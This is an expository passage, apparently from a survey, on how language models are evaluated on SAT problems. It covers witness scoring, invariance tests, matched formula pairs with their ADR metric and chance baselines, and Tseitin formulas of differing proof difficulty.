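On satisfiable 200-clause MonoBridge formulas, Llama 3.3 gave the right verdict 98.3% of the time but never gave a valid assignment. A bias toward answering SAT explains the verdicts well enough, since the model also answered SAT on 88.3% of the UNSAT formulas. Its assignments for the smallest EquivalenceCore formulas also look like guesses. Ten clauses in these formulas tie five variables to others, so a random assignment satisfies all ten one time in 32, or about 3%. Llama's assignments were valid for 1.7% of prompts, or one in 60.

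GPT-OSS-120B's results are harder to explain. It gave the correct verdict on every 50-clause EquivalenceCore formula but a valid assignment for only 8.3% of them. It doesn't always answer SAT, since it recognised more than 90% of the UNSAT formulas with up to 20 clauses and 56.7% of those with 50. It may have correctly detected that the EquivalenceCore formulas contain no conflict, then made mistakes while writing out the values. But all formulas in a family have the same label, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have detected a contradiction in an EquivalenceCore formula. Neither GPT-OSS-120B nor Llama 3.3 ever reached the token limit, so unfinished answers don't explain the low rate of valid assignments.

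The structure of a formula also affected its difficulty when the number of clauses was fixed. MonoBridge was hardest when the positive and negated groups were about equal in size. The models did better when one group dominated, and Es-sebbani and colleagues take this as a sign that the models set variables by majority. EquivalenceCore was harder when there were more free variables for each tied one. The position of the bridge clause in the list made no significant difference, probably because many models first restate the clauses as an unordered set.

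### What a wrong assignment can hide

A single wrong value can invalidate a witness, so a model can score low even when most of its values are correct. Fifty EquivalenceCore clauses tie 25 variables to others. If a model gets each of these ties right 90.5% of the time, independently, it gets all 25 right in 8% of cases, which is GPT-OSS-120B's score.

In MonoBridge, a more extreme example, setting all variables in the positive group to true and all those in the negated group to false satisfies 199 of 200 clauses and violates only the bridge. A model that did this every time would have a witness score of zero, the same as a model that gave random values.

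Partial credit for each satisfied clause would also have a high chance level. A random assignment satisfies, on average, 75% of two-literal clauses and 87.5% of three-literal ones, and the MonoBridge assignment above would earn 99.5% even though the model hadn't dealt with the only clause that needs any thought. It is better to keep the strict score and report the number of violated clauses next to it.

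A valid witness proves that the formula is satisfiable, but not that the model searched for a solution. Anyone who knows how MonoBridge formulas are built can solve all of them by starting from the assignment above and setting the negated-group variable that appears in the bridge to true. The witness score excludes lucky verdicts, but detecting shortcuts that produce real solutions still requires the feature-only baselines described earlier.

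### Changes that can't alter the answer

An evaluator can rename a formula's variables, reorder its clauses, reorder the literals within a clause, or swap a variable with its negation everywhere without changing whether the formula is satisfiable. If x₁ and x₃ trade places throughout the earlier five-clause formula, the witness (false, false, true) becomes (true, false, false), and the problem is otherwise the same. When a model answers SAT to one version and UNSAT to another, the evaluator can tell without solving the formula that one of the answers is wrong.

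This is *invariance testing*. It detects methods that depend on names or positions, but a model can also pass by giving the same wrong answer each time, for example by always answering SAT, so evaluators should measure accuracy too. When the model gives witnesses, evaluators should compare the validity of the assignments rather than the assignments themselves, because a formula can have several solutions and the model may find a different one each time.

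Es-sebbani and colleagues compared their generator's clause order with a random order on four of the models. The order made a significant difference in all four families, though a smaller one for ImplicationCycle. Shuffling raised accuracy on EquivalenceCore, although it is usually thought to make a problem harder because related clauses end up far apart. The researchers suggest that a run of neighbouring clauses can lead a model to commit early to a wrong idea of the structure, and that shuffling breaks up the run. An evaluator who tested only the generator's order would have underestimated the models on this family.

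They also padded formulas with filler clauses about new variables. Filler lowered accuracy on the three satisfiable families when the rest of the formula stayed the same, but it also made the prompts longer, so comparing prompts of equal length is more informative. For EquivalenceCore, 20 real clauses plus 30 filler clauses could be easier than 50 real ones, so prompt length can't be the only reason larger formulas are harder. In their written reasoning, models that failed to merge equal variables into one kept rechecking the same local constraints, which seems to have been harder for them than ignoring filler.

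In another experiment, the researchers took 50 Backbone clauses and added a copy with new names. Someone who notices the copy can solve the first half and reuse the solution. The models rarely detected the copy, and the doubled formulas were about as hard as formulas with 100 different clauses. The result was similar whether the copy came at the end or the two sets alternated. This suggests that the models worked through the clauses without much of an overview of the whole formula. It isn't a failure of invariance, because a solver doesn't have to look for copies.

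### Why a story is a weaker test

The six templates produced similar accuracy, so it made little difference whether a formula was about doors or party guests. The template about teams leaves out "or both", so a strict reader could take its "either … or" to mean exactly one, whereas the other five make clear that both halves may hold. This small flaw had no visible effect on accuracy.

Es-sebbani and colleagues then had a language model rewrite each clause as a short passage in a spy, heist or detective story. Accuracy dropped by about 25 points at comparable clause counts, and detective stories were the hardest. The underlying formulas had not changed, but it would be wrong to attribute the whole drop to poor reasoning.

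A story adds a reading task, because the model has to work out which two characters a passage links and what it implies about each before it can start on the logic. The instructions asked for two or three sentences per clause, so a 50-clause formula becomes a text of 100 to 150 sentences, much longer than the template version. The story may also change a clause's meaning. To check every passage, the researchers asked a model which two characters it discussed and which state it gave each of them. A passage stating that both things are true would pass that check, although the clause requires only that at least one is. The researchers report that 95.4% of clauses passed at the first attempt, which shows that the characters and their states were usually recoverable but is weak evidence that the passages kept the "or" between them. If 1% of clauses changed meaning, about 40% of 50-clause stories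 would be affected.

Renaming and reordering avoid these problems because a program can do them exactly and the prompt stays about the same length. When accuracy falls on a problem rewritten as a story, the evaluator still has to check whether the model misread the text, perhaps by asking it to translate the story back into clauses, as Hazra and colleagues did with the puzzles about dishes.

*SATQuest* allows a cleaner comparison by presenting each formula in four ways. "Math" uses the usual symbols, as in x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃. DIMACS uses lines of numbers. "Story" turns clauses into a group of friends' cookie preferences, and "DualStory" describes what would make each friend unhappy, so that "or" becomes "and". Accuracy was highest with Math, followed by DIMACS, and lowest with the two stories. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model at 56% overall, was fairly steady across all four.

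The stories again rely on the reader to infer the intended meaning. A sentence like "Alice will be happy if she gets" one of three cookies does not by itself rule out that she is happy without any of them. The researchers used one fixed story template and did not test paraphrases, so that particular wording may explain some of the gap.

The drop from Math to DIMACS is better evidence of sensitivity to format, since both present only the clauses. When the task was to find an assignment, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell by 9% and QwQ-32B's by 10%. Both models often reasoned directly on the lines of numbers and mixed up signs or failed to apply the rule that one true literal satisfies a clause. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, which did worse overall, sometimes translated the lines into symbols first, and their accuracy depended less on the format.

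Zhao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, to find assignments for formulas in Math notation. It got better at formulas larger than those it had trained on, but hardly any better at formulas written in DIMACS or as stories. So a model can extend what it has learned to larger problems and still depend on how they are written.

The text around a formula can also change a model's answer. Sourav and Balwani found that Llama3-70B called more UNSAT formulas satisfiable under two alternative prompt framings than under the baseline.

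### Random variation or sensitivity to wording?

A model can give different answers to the same prompt because it usually picks each token partly at random. If it solves a formula 80% of the time, two runs will disagree, one right and one wrong, in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases. So if an evaluator renames the variables and 32% of the results flip, that is no evidence that the model is sensitive to names.

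Separating the effect of format from random variation between runs requires repeated runs of every version. Suppose a model always solves a formula written in symbols and solves the DIMACS version 60% of the time. Two runs with symbols never give different results, and two runs with DIMACS do so 48% of the time, for an average of 24%. A run with symbols and a run with DIMACS give different results 40% of the time, and the extra 16 points are due to the format. In general, this excess is the square of the difference between the two success rates, here (1 − 0.6)². Small differences in success rate therefore barely change the number of flipped answers, and are easier to find by comparing the average accuracy of the two versions.

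Comparing averages can miss the effect of changing names, which may help on some formulas and hurt on others. The average then stays the same while more answers flip, so it makes sense to report both the average and the number of flips.

The *SATQuest* comparison of formats uses a single run per model. With 140 formulas, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points, so a drop of 9 or 10 points in one model is only suggestive. The result is more convincing because two models show it. Setting the temperature to zero makes repeated runs nearly identical but doesn't solve the problem. A model that gives two answers nearly equal probability will then produce the same one every time until a trivial change in wording switches its answer, so it will look far more sensitive to wording than it is.

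The models in these SAT experiments are all at least a year old. For current models, the best evidence on consistency comes from a benchmark of easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 544 text and image questions, grouped into families of an original and three close variants. Each original had to be easy for people, and at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had to have failed it at least once in four tries, so the set is not a fair sample of easy questions. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. When a family counted only if a model answered all four questions correctly four times each, their average fell to 85.8%.

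Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of the 136 families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 right in 80.5% of the families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 73.7%, and the weakest model in 18.6%.

Part of the drop in score on the stricter test is arithmetic. If Astra's 2.2% error rate applied evenly and independently to all the questions, it would get 16 out of 16 in only 70% of the families. It did much better than that, so its errors must be concentrated. It gave about 48 wrong answers across 136 families of 16, and they fall in only about ten families, an average of nearly five each.

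Five failures out of 16 could mean that the model is sensitive to the variant, always failing one of the four and almost always passing the others. It could also mean that the model is unsure about the whole family and fails about a third of the time whatever the wording. The family score doesn't distinguish between these cases. The relevant comparison is between the family score and the score that Kelly and colleagues define for repeated runs of a single question. Even a clear difference between the two scores would be weaker evidence than a difference found with renamed formulas, because the variants can change the objects and layout as well as the wording, and some may be harder.

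Most of the failures also have little to do with logic, since errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. Current models may therefore be more consistent on written formulas than these family scores suggest, but confirming this would require repeated runs on renamed and reordered formulas.

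## Pairs of formulas that differ by a single edit

A model that always answers SAT passes every invariance test. A different kind of test uses *matched pairs* of formulas that differ by one small edit, where one formula is SAT and the other is UNSAT. A rule that uses only features the two formulas share, such as their clause count, must give both the same answer, so it gets exactly one of them right. It therefore scores 50% on a set of such pairs, however well it does on ordinary random formulas.

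The idea also applies outside logic. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposed testing language models on groups of slightly altered examples and counting a group as correct only if the model answers every member correctly. Experts write those examples by hand, but with formulas a program can make the edit and a solver can confirm that the answer has changed.

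### Building a pair one clause at a time

An influential recipe comes from Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*. They used it to train NeuroSAT, a neural network that predicts whether a formula is satisfiable. For a chosen number of variables, the generator works like this:

1. Draw a clause length at random (a little over four on average), pick that many different variables, and negate each with probability one half.
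2. Add the clause and ask a conventional solver whether the formula is still satisfiable.
3. Repeat until a new clause makes the formula UNSAT. This is one member of the pair.
4. Negate one literal in that last clause to get the SAT member.

The final step, negating one literal in the last clause, always makes the formula satisfiable again. Before that clause was added, the formula had at least one solution. The clause rules out all of those solutions, so every literal in it is false in each of them. The negated literal is therefore true in each of them, and they all satisfy the edited formula.

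The five-clause formula from earlier has three solutions. Suppose the generator adds x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃, which rules out false-false-true, and ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃, which rules out true-false-false. Adding ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ rules out the remaining solution, true-true-true, and makes the formula UNSAT. Negating the first literal of this clause gives x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃, which makes true-true-true a solution again.

Both versions have three variables, eight clauses and 24 literals, but some of their surface features differ. In the UNSAT version, every variable appears four times positively and four times negated. In the SAT version, x₁ appears five times positively and three times negated, and one clause appears twice. A rule that labels perfectly balanced formulas UNSAT and all others SAT would get this pair right. This shortcut mostly stops working in larger formulas. NeuroSAT's test formulas have 40 variables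 and almost 200 clauses, and changing one sign alters the balance far less than the balance already varies from formula to formula. A rule with a cutoff on literal balance would get a pair right only if the two formulas happened to fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

In this recipe, the clause that decides whether the formula is satisfiable always comes last. A language model reads the clauses in order, so it could exploit this, but NeuroSAT can't because it treats them as an unordered set. Anyone who knows the recipe can find any solution to the other clauses and check it against the last one. The formula is SAT if the solution satisfies that clause and UNSAT if it doesn't. One assignment is then enough to identify an UNSAT formula, which would normally require ruling out every assignment.

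The last clause of the UNSAT member also gives a weaker clue that needs no search. It tends to contain the rarer signs, because solutions tend to follow the signs that occur most often. An evaluator who gives the formula as text should therefore shuffle the clauses and vary which literal the program negates. Both members need the same shuffle, or they would also differ in clause order, which Es-sebbani's group found can change accuracy.

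After training on millions of these problems, NeuroSAT correctly classified 85% of new 40-variable formulas (96% of the UNSAT ones and 73% of the SAT ones). Selsam and colleagues could read a valid assignment from the network's internal state for 70% of the SAT formulas. The network apparently searched for a solution and answered UNSAT until it found one, so its 96% accuracy on UNSAT formulas doesn't mean that it could prove them UNSAT.

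Pairing removes clues that both formulas share, but the edit that separates them can create a new one. In another experiment with the same kind of network, the researchers put one of three small contradictions, of three to nine clauses, in every UNSAT formula. Its SAT partner was identical except for one negated literal in the contradiction. The network reached 100% accuracy, apparently by memorising the contradictions.

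### Editing complete UNSAT formulas

Zhao and colleagues adapted this method for *SATQuest*, but they fix the number of clauses in advance. Their program draws complete formulas until one is UNSAT, then flips signs at random until it becomes satisfiable. This can take several flips, because no particular clause is known to have caused the contradiction. They count a verdict as correct only if the model is right about both formulas.

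Zhang and colleagues started from the low-density UNSAT formulas of their second experiment. They tried up to three kinds of edit, in this order:

1. Flip the sign of one literal in a randomly chosen clause.
2. Replace one literal with a literal of another variable.
3. Delete one clause.

They stopped as soon as a solver found the formula satisfiable. This happened for every formula, which gave them 70 pairs at each size. Their *Accurate Differentiation Rate* (ADR) is the share of pairs in which a model answers both members correctly.

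They report an ADR close to 1 on the smallest formulas. That can't be true of every model, because they also report that accuracy on small UNSAT formulas varied widely. At 25 variables and above, every model except GPT-5 (August 2025) had an accuracy of around 50%, and models without extended reasoning typically had an ADR below 0.2. GPT-5 had an ADR of 0.79 at 25 variables.

In an extra run with 50 variables, GPT-5's ADR was 0.35, but only about 20% of its attempts finished before the time limit. That figure must exclude the unfinished attempts, because counting them as failures would have kept the ADR at or below about 0.20. If this run also used 70 pairs, at most about 14 were complete, and GPT-5 got about five right. Counting time-outs as wrong would lower its ADR to about 0.07. Without a time limit, the ADR could have been anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.87, so this run can't show how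 much GPT-5's ability declined.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 2-SAT, which requires no trial and error, using 70 pairs at each of five sizes from 5 to 50 variables. GPT-5's ADR stayed high at every size they gave it. DeepSeek's reasoning model struggled at 25 variables, and Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, failed almost every pair with more than 10 variables. Opus 4 recognised very few of the larger UNSAT formulas, so a bias toward answering SAT explains its low ADR well.

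### How simple guessers score

Let r_S be the share of SAT formulas that a model gets right, and r_U the share of UNSAT formulas. Accuracy on a set of pairs is the average of the two, and ADR must lie within these limits:

max(0, r_S + r_U − 1) ≤ ADR ≤ min(r_S, r_U)

The upper limit holds because the number of pairs a model gets right can't exceed the number of SAT formulas it gets right, or the number of UNSAT formulas. ADR reaches the lower limit when every error is in a different pair. For NeuroSAT's accuracies of 73% and 96%, ADR must be between 0.69 and 0.73. If errors on the two formulas in a pair are independent, ADR equals r_S × r_U.

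The table compares this product with the ADR for several invented models.

| Behaviour | r_S | r_U | Accuracy | r_S × r_U | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Answers SAT 90% of the time, at random | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Always answers SAT | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Uses only shared features, and answers SAT for half the pairs | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
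| Recognises a fifth of UNSAT formulas, otherwise answers SAT | 100% | 20% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Solves half the pairs, flips a coin on the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Flipping a coin gives an average ADR of 0.25, and random guessing that favours one answer gives less. The scores below 0.2 in the 3-SAT experiment are therefore lower than the coin-flip average. Zhang and colleagues take them as a sign that reasoning collapses as formulas grow, but accuracy near 50% already shows that these models could hardly tell the formulas apart. The extra drop in ADR may only reflect their bias toward SAT. ADR can also rank models in the wrong order. A model that recognises a fifth of the UNSAT formulas and answers SAT to everything else has some ability, but its ADR is 0.2, which is lower than the average for coin flips.

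Pairing adds the most information when ADR differs from r_S × r_U. A model that uses only features shared by both members of a pair can get half of each kind of formula right and still never get a whole pair right. An ADR well below the product therefore suggests that the model responds to shared features. ADR rises above the product when some pairs are much easier than others, because a model then tends to get both members right or both wrong. The two effects can cancel out, so an ADR close to the product doesn't rule out the use of shared features.

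In one of Zhang's additional experiments, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.77 and an ADR of 0.60 on pairs of graph-colouring problems. The other reported figures imply class accuracies of about 0.76 and 0.78, so independent errors would give an ADR of about 0.59. The ADR therefore adds little to the two class accuracies, although the researchers present the result as evidence that accuracy overstates reasoning ability.

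*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found the same thing with published pairs of edited texts. For every model, the share of pairs with both members answered correctly was within 0.008 of the product of the model's accuracies on the two members. In *Lost with a Map* (2026), by contrast, Qwen-7B-IT was right on 43.4% of single items but only 2.7% of pairs whose members have different correct values. If it were equally accurate on both members and its errors were independent, it would get about 19% of the pairs right. It probably often chose the same value for both members.

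Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, propose another way to compare a pair score with accuracy. Suppose a model gives a correct answers on n pairs and gets c whole pairs right. The number of ways to place the correct answers so that this happens is

C(n, c) · C(n − c, a − 2c) · 2^(a − 2c)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c pairs out of n. *Relative consistency* is the share of all possible placements of the a correct answers that give c or fewer whole pairs. With 100 pairs, a model with 65% accuracy and 45 correct pairs has a relative consistency of 93.0%. A model with 75% accuracy and 55 correct pairs has only 37.1%, although it is better on both counts.

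The measure treats all instances as equally hard and doesn't separate the two labels, so a model that always answers SAT scores almost zero, the same as one that relies on clause counts. For satisfiability, reporting r_S, r_U and ADR together is more informative. Requiring a valid assignment with every SAT answer would also remove most of the credit for lucky guesses.

### Clues and oddities in the edited formulas

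Deleting a clause makes the SAT member slightly shorter. A prompted model can hardly use this difference, but a model trained on such pairs might. In the 100-variable set, the UNSAT formulas have densities from 3.5 to 4.0, which means 350 to 400 clauses in steps of 10. A SAT formula made by deletion has one clause fewer, such as 349 or 359. A rule that answers UNSAT when the clause count is a multiple of ten, and SAT otherwise, would get all of these pairs right. Using only sign flips avoids this problem.

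The SAT members also differ from ordinary SAT formulas. Changing one clause can make an UNSAT formula satisfiable only if the other clauses have solutions and the original clause rules out all of them. The three variables in that clause must therefore have the same values in every solution of the SAT member. Ordinary formulas at these densities usually have many solutions and few variables fixed in this way, so finding a satisfying assignment may be harder for the edited formulas.

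At larger sizes, some of the rare low-density UNSAT formulas may contain a contradiction among just a few clauses, which a model could find without considering the rest of the formula. An evaluator can check this by using a solver to extract a minimal contradictory subset of clauses from each formula and reporting the subsets' sizes. If they are small, a high ADR shows that the model can find small contradictions, but not whether it can succeed on formulas that need a longer proof.

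The matched pairs of Pan and colleagues have higher densities, where UNSAT formulas are much more common. At the sizes used in training, their networks classified at least 99.8% of these formulas correctly, so by the lower limit above, they must have classified both formulas correctly in at least 99.6% of the pairs.

### The same pairs as graphs and packings

Zhang and colleagues also converted their 3-SAT pairs into two other kinds of problem. One is *vertex cover*, where the question is whether some set of at most k nodes in a graph touches every edge. The other is a 3D packing problem, where the question is whether objects fit into a grid of positions under given constraints. Each converted problem has a solution exactly when the original formula is satisfiable.

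At 25 variables, GPT-5's ADR fell from 0.79 on the formulas to about 0.27 on the graphs, close to the coin-flip level. But converting the formulas to graphs makes the problems much larger. In the textbook conversion, a formula with 25 variables and 100 clauses becomes a graph with 350 nodes and 625 edges, and the model must decide whether 225 nodes can cover all the edges. GPT-5 may have failed because the prompt was longer or the task less familiar, even if it could solve the underlying formula.

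Across all models, the answers for a formula and its graph agreed in 75.3% of cases, and the answers for a formula and its packing agreed in 80.2%. The researchers see this as a sign that models apply stable decision rules across representations. But a model that answers yes at random with probability 0.9 would give matching answers in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, so a bias toward yes in both representations could produce this much agreement.

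The disagreements are more informative because exactly one of the two answers must be right. When a formula and its graph received different answers, the formula's answer was right 73% of the time, so accuracy was about 11 points higher on formulas than on graphs. Between formulas and packings, the figure was 53% and the accuracy difference was only about one point.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) corrects for this kind of chance agreement. Its pairs have the same answer but different wording, such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and "Bob is behind Amy". The paper rescales agreement so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, q² + (1 − q)², where q is the share of yes answers. Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers on 75.3% of pairs with eight names, but its corrected score averaged 0.00 over all sizes. A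 model that always answers yes gets both answers right in half of these pairs, but would do so in none of the pairs with opposite answers.

In the same study, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting gave matching answers on 99.4% of pairs with up to 1,024 names. In a separate test with 2,048 names, it was right on 94.0% of the original problems but only 65.0% of the reworded ones. That test also presented the problems differently, so length alone may not explain the drop.

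### Newer models on solvable and impossible twins

No one seems to have published ADR results on formula pairs for the newest models. The closest recent test is in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026), which gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair is solvable, and a single changed value or assumption makes the other impossible. In one example, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads must lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but in the impossible version a gauge shows it 2.84 mm lower. Models had to report "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn them that a problem might be flawed.

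OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems. Opus 4.8 rejected only seven and Haiku 4.5 only two, so some models still have a strong bias toward giving a solution. The ability to reject impossible problems was partly separate from the ability to solve solvable ones. GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 impossible problems, far more than Opus 4.8, but solved fewer problems on another set of 25 solvable ones (16 against 19).

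The open model gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025, rejected 10 of the impossible problems and 14 of the solvable twins. For each solvable problem it rejected, the only reason it gave was that the calculation was too difficult to do by hand. Without the solvable twins, the 10 rejections of impossible problems might have looked like some ability to find flaws.

Anthropic's Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, and in 11 of them the model solved a corrected version and reported "solved". Anyone scoring only the final status would wrongly conclude that the models had missed the flaw.

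These problems require checking the given data against a calculation. This takes much less trial and error than solving a hard formula, so a perfect score here does not imply a high ADR on pairs with 50 variables. The wording of the options also affected the scores. When Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked four models to explain the defect, three rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

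## Matching size while varying proof difficulty

The two formulas in a matched pair are almost the same size but have different answers. An evaluator can also keep both the size and the answer fixed and vary how much work a proof takes. This tests whether formulas that are hard for a conventional solver are also hard for a language model, as many evaluations assume.

The assumption is plausible. Pan and colleagues proved that a transformer can decide 3-SAT by writing out deductions and backtracking as a solver does, and a model that worked this way would need more steps on problems where a solver meets more conflicts. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) found something like this in *ZebraLogic*, using 1,000 logic-grid puzzles with clues about who lives in each house in a row, what they drink and other details. They ran the Z3 solver on each puzzle 32 times and averaged its conflicts. Most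 models struggled on puzzles with more than 20 conflicts. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, used about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, and its token use levelled off above 30.

But the grids ranged from 2×2 to 6×6, so the answer grew from 4 cells to 36, all of which had to be right. Larger grids also tend to need more clues. The puzzles in *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (2026) come closer to separating size from difficulty, because they cause many more conflicts than the original puzzles but have a similar number of ways to fill the grid. However, they come from a different generator with a restricted vocabulary, so comparing the two sets would still mix several changes.

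*SATURN* (2025) rejects solver effort as a measure of difficulty and uses the expected number of solutions instead. It argues that a solver's phase transition is hardly visible in step-by-step reasoning. Random 3-SAT can't show which measure is better, because changing a formula's density changes both the expected number of solutions and the solver's work. Separating the two requires formulas with a more deliberate structure.

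### A contradiction built from a graph

The logician Grigori Tseitin introduced a suitable kind of formula in the 1960s. A *Tseitin formula* starts from a graph, with one true-or-false variable for each edge and a label of 0 or 1 on each vertex. It requires an odd number of true edges at each vertex labelled 1 and an even number at each vertex labelled 0.

Nordström (2015), in *On the Interplay Between Proof Complexity and SAT Solving*, uses a triangle with edges x, y and z and labels 1, 0 and 0:

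- The vertex labelled 1 touches x and y, so exactly one of them is true: (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y).
- One vertex labelled 0 touches x and z, so they are equal: (x ∨ ¬z) ∧ (¬x ∨ z).
- The other touches y and z, so they are equal too: (y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (¬y ∨ z).

Adding up the number of true edges at each of the three vertices counts each true edge twice, once at each end, so the sum must be even. The labels add up to 1, so the sum must also be odd, which is impossible. The same argument works for any graph whose labels have an odd total. If the graph is connected and the total is even, a solution always exists, so changing any single label in a connected graph changes the answer. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026) therefore describes satisfiability here as a global property of the graph.

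Anyone who recognises a Tseitin formula on a connected graph can decide it quickly by reading off the vertex labels and checking whether their sum is even or odd. A vertex is labelled 1 if each of its clauses has an even number of negations, and 0 if each has an odd number. These formulas are hard only for methods that don't use this parity argument, including those in most conventional solvers.

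### Why expanders need long proofs and ladders do not

That method is *resolution*. Its only rule combines two clauses that disagree about one variable: from C ∨ x and D ∨ ¬x, it derives C ∨ D. A proof of UNSAT ends when the rule produces a clause with no literals, which nothing can satisfy. For the triangle, this takes five steps:

1. x ∨ y and ¬y ∨ z give x ∨ z.
2. x ∨ z and x ∨ ¬z give x.
3. ¬x ∨ ¬y and y ∨ ¬z give ¬x ∨ ¬z.
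4. ¬x ∨ ¬z and ¬x ∨ z give ¬x.
5. x and ¬x give the empty clause.

Nordström explains that, preprocessing aside, one can extract a resolution proof from the record of a modern solver's search. If every resolution proof of a formula is long, the solver's run must therefore be long too.

In a larger graph, adding up the rules for a group of vertices gives a parity rule about the edges that leave the group. Edges inside the group cancel out because the sum counts them twice. A parity rule on k variables takes 2^(k−1) clauses of k literals each, so the length of the proof depends on how many edges leave the groups whose combined rules it derives.

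A *ladder* graph has two rails joined by rungs. A proof can start at one end and add one vertex at a time, with at most three edges leading out of the part it has covered. Each intermediate rule therefore needs at most four clauses, and the proof grows roughly in proportion to the ladder. *Hardness of Random Reordered Encodings of Parity for Resolution and CDCL* (2024) gives the general bound, which implies short proofs for any graph with small *treewidth*, a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree that equals 2 for a ladder.

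An *expander* is a sparse graph in which any group of up to half the vertices has a number of outgoing edges at least proportional to the group's size. On the way from single vertices to the whole graph, the proof must pass through a medium-sized group, where it needs very long clauses. Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1987 that resolution proofs for these formulas grow exponentially. A later theorem by Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson gives a general reason: if every proof of a formula of size N contains a clause of at least w literals, then every proof has length at least about e^(cw²/N), for some constant c.

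*Pigeonhole formulas*, another standard hard case, encode the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes without sharing. Each variable stands for one pairing of pigeon and hole, so four pigeons and three holes give 12 variables, along with 22 clauses. A person can see the contradiction by counting, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs a number of steps exponential in n.

### Similar density, different proofs

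Jiang and Cai (2026), in *Beyond Clause Count*, tested language models on Tseitin formulas from several kinds of graph while controlling the number of clauses. Formulas from some kinds of graph were much harder than others at the same clause budget, so clause count alone can't explain the models' difficulties. But the number of variables, input length and clause length still differed between the kinds of graph, and they compared whole families, not individual formulas. Overall accuracy also often hid a strong bias toward one answer.

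Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, used a tighter design. The hard formulas come from random graphs with three edges at every vertex, which are very likely to be expanders when they are large. The easy ones come from ladders of about the same size. All are UNSAT, no clause has more than three literals, and the densities are close. Verma first measured how many conflicts each kind caused for a solver called Glucose:

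| Variables (expander / ladder) | 12 / 10 | 18 / 16 | 24 / 22 | 36 / 34 | 48 / 46 | 60 / 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median conflicts, expander | 28.5 | 68.5 | 113 | 550 | 2,551 | 5,550 |
| Median conflicts, ladder | 8 | 20 | 33 | 59 | 84 | 117 |
| Ratio of mean conflicts | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 10.2 | 28.5 | 51.4 |

Five other solvers also found the expander formulas harder, by a factor of at least 7 from 36 variables on.

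Llama 3.3 70B (2024), Llama 4 Maverick (2025) and Mistral Large 3 (2025) then each classified 243 formulas: 60 expander, 60 ladder, 60 random SAT (density about 3), 60 random UNSAT (density about 6) and three pigeonhole formulas. The models received the formulas in DIMACS format and had to answer with only a verdict. Answers without a readable verdict counted as abstentions and were marked wrong. The table shows percent accuracy.

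| Formulas | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random SAT | 92 | 100 | 38 |
| Expander | 18 | 53 | 30 |
| Ladder | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Random UNSAT | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Pigeonhole (three formulas) | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Ladder minus expander | +20 (p = 0.015) | −32 (p < 0.001) | +17 (p = 0.060) |

Two models did somewhat better on ladders and Llama 4 did much worse, whereas all three should have done clearly better if the solver's difficulty carried over to them. Pooled over the three models, the difference is +1.7 points (p = 0.74). Across all the UNSAT formulas, correct answers were slightly more common where Glucose had met more conflicts (r = +0.15), partly because two of the models almost never got the random UNSAT formulas right, though these were easy for the solver.

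This is good evidence against a rule that holds for every model, but weaker evidence that proof difficulty doesn't matter. The factor of 51 is for formulas of about 60 variables, but the models were given Tseitin formulas only at the three smallest sizes, where the solver's gap was about 3.5. (Verma's full range of 12 to 30 variables includes the pigeonhole formulas.) The sizes also match least closely there. An expander formula with 12 variables has 32 clauses, while its ladder counterpart has 24.

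At that size, the word "expander" means little. Only five connected graphs have eight vertices with three edges at each, and two of them are ladders with their ends joined, one with a twist. Verma kept the formulas small because the models' accuracy approached zero on larger ones, so these models could not show a difference at the sizes where the solver's gap is large.

A model could also score well on the Tseitin formulas by reacting to their appearance, because every one in the test is UNSAT and accuracy on them is just the share of UNSAT answers. Llama 4 called every random formula SAT, at both low and high density, but called about half the expander formulas UNSAT. It may have found real contradictions in the expander formulas or only reacted to their unusual look. The ladders also look different, because their four corner vertices have only two edges each and produce two-literal clauses,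 which make up about 20% of all clauses in the ladder formulas that the models saw.

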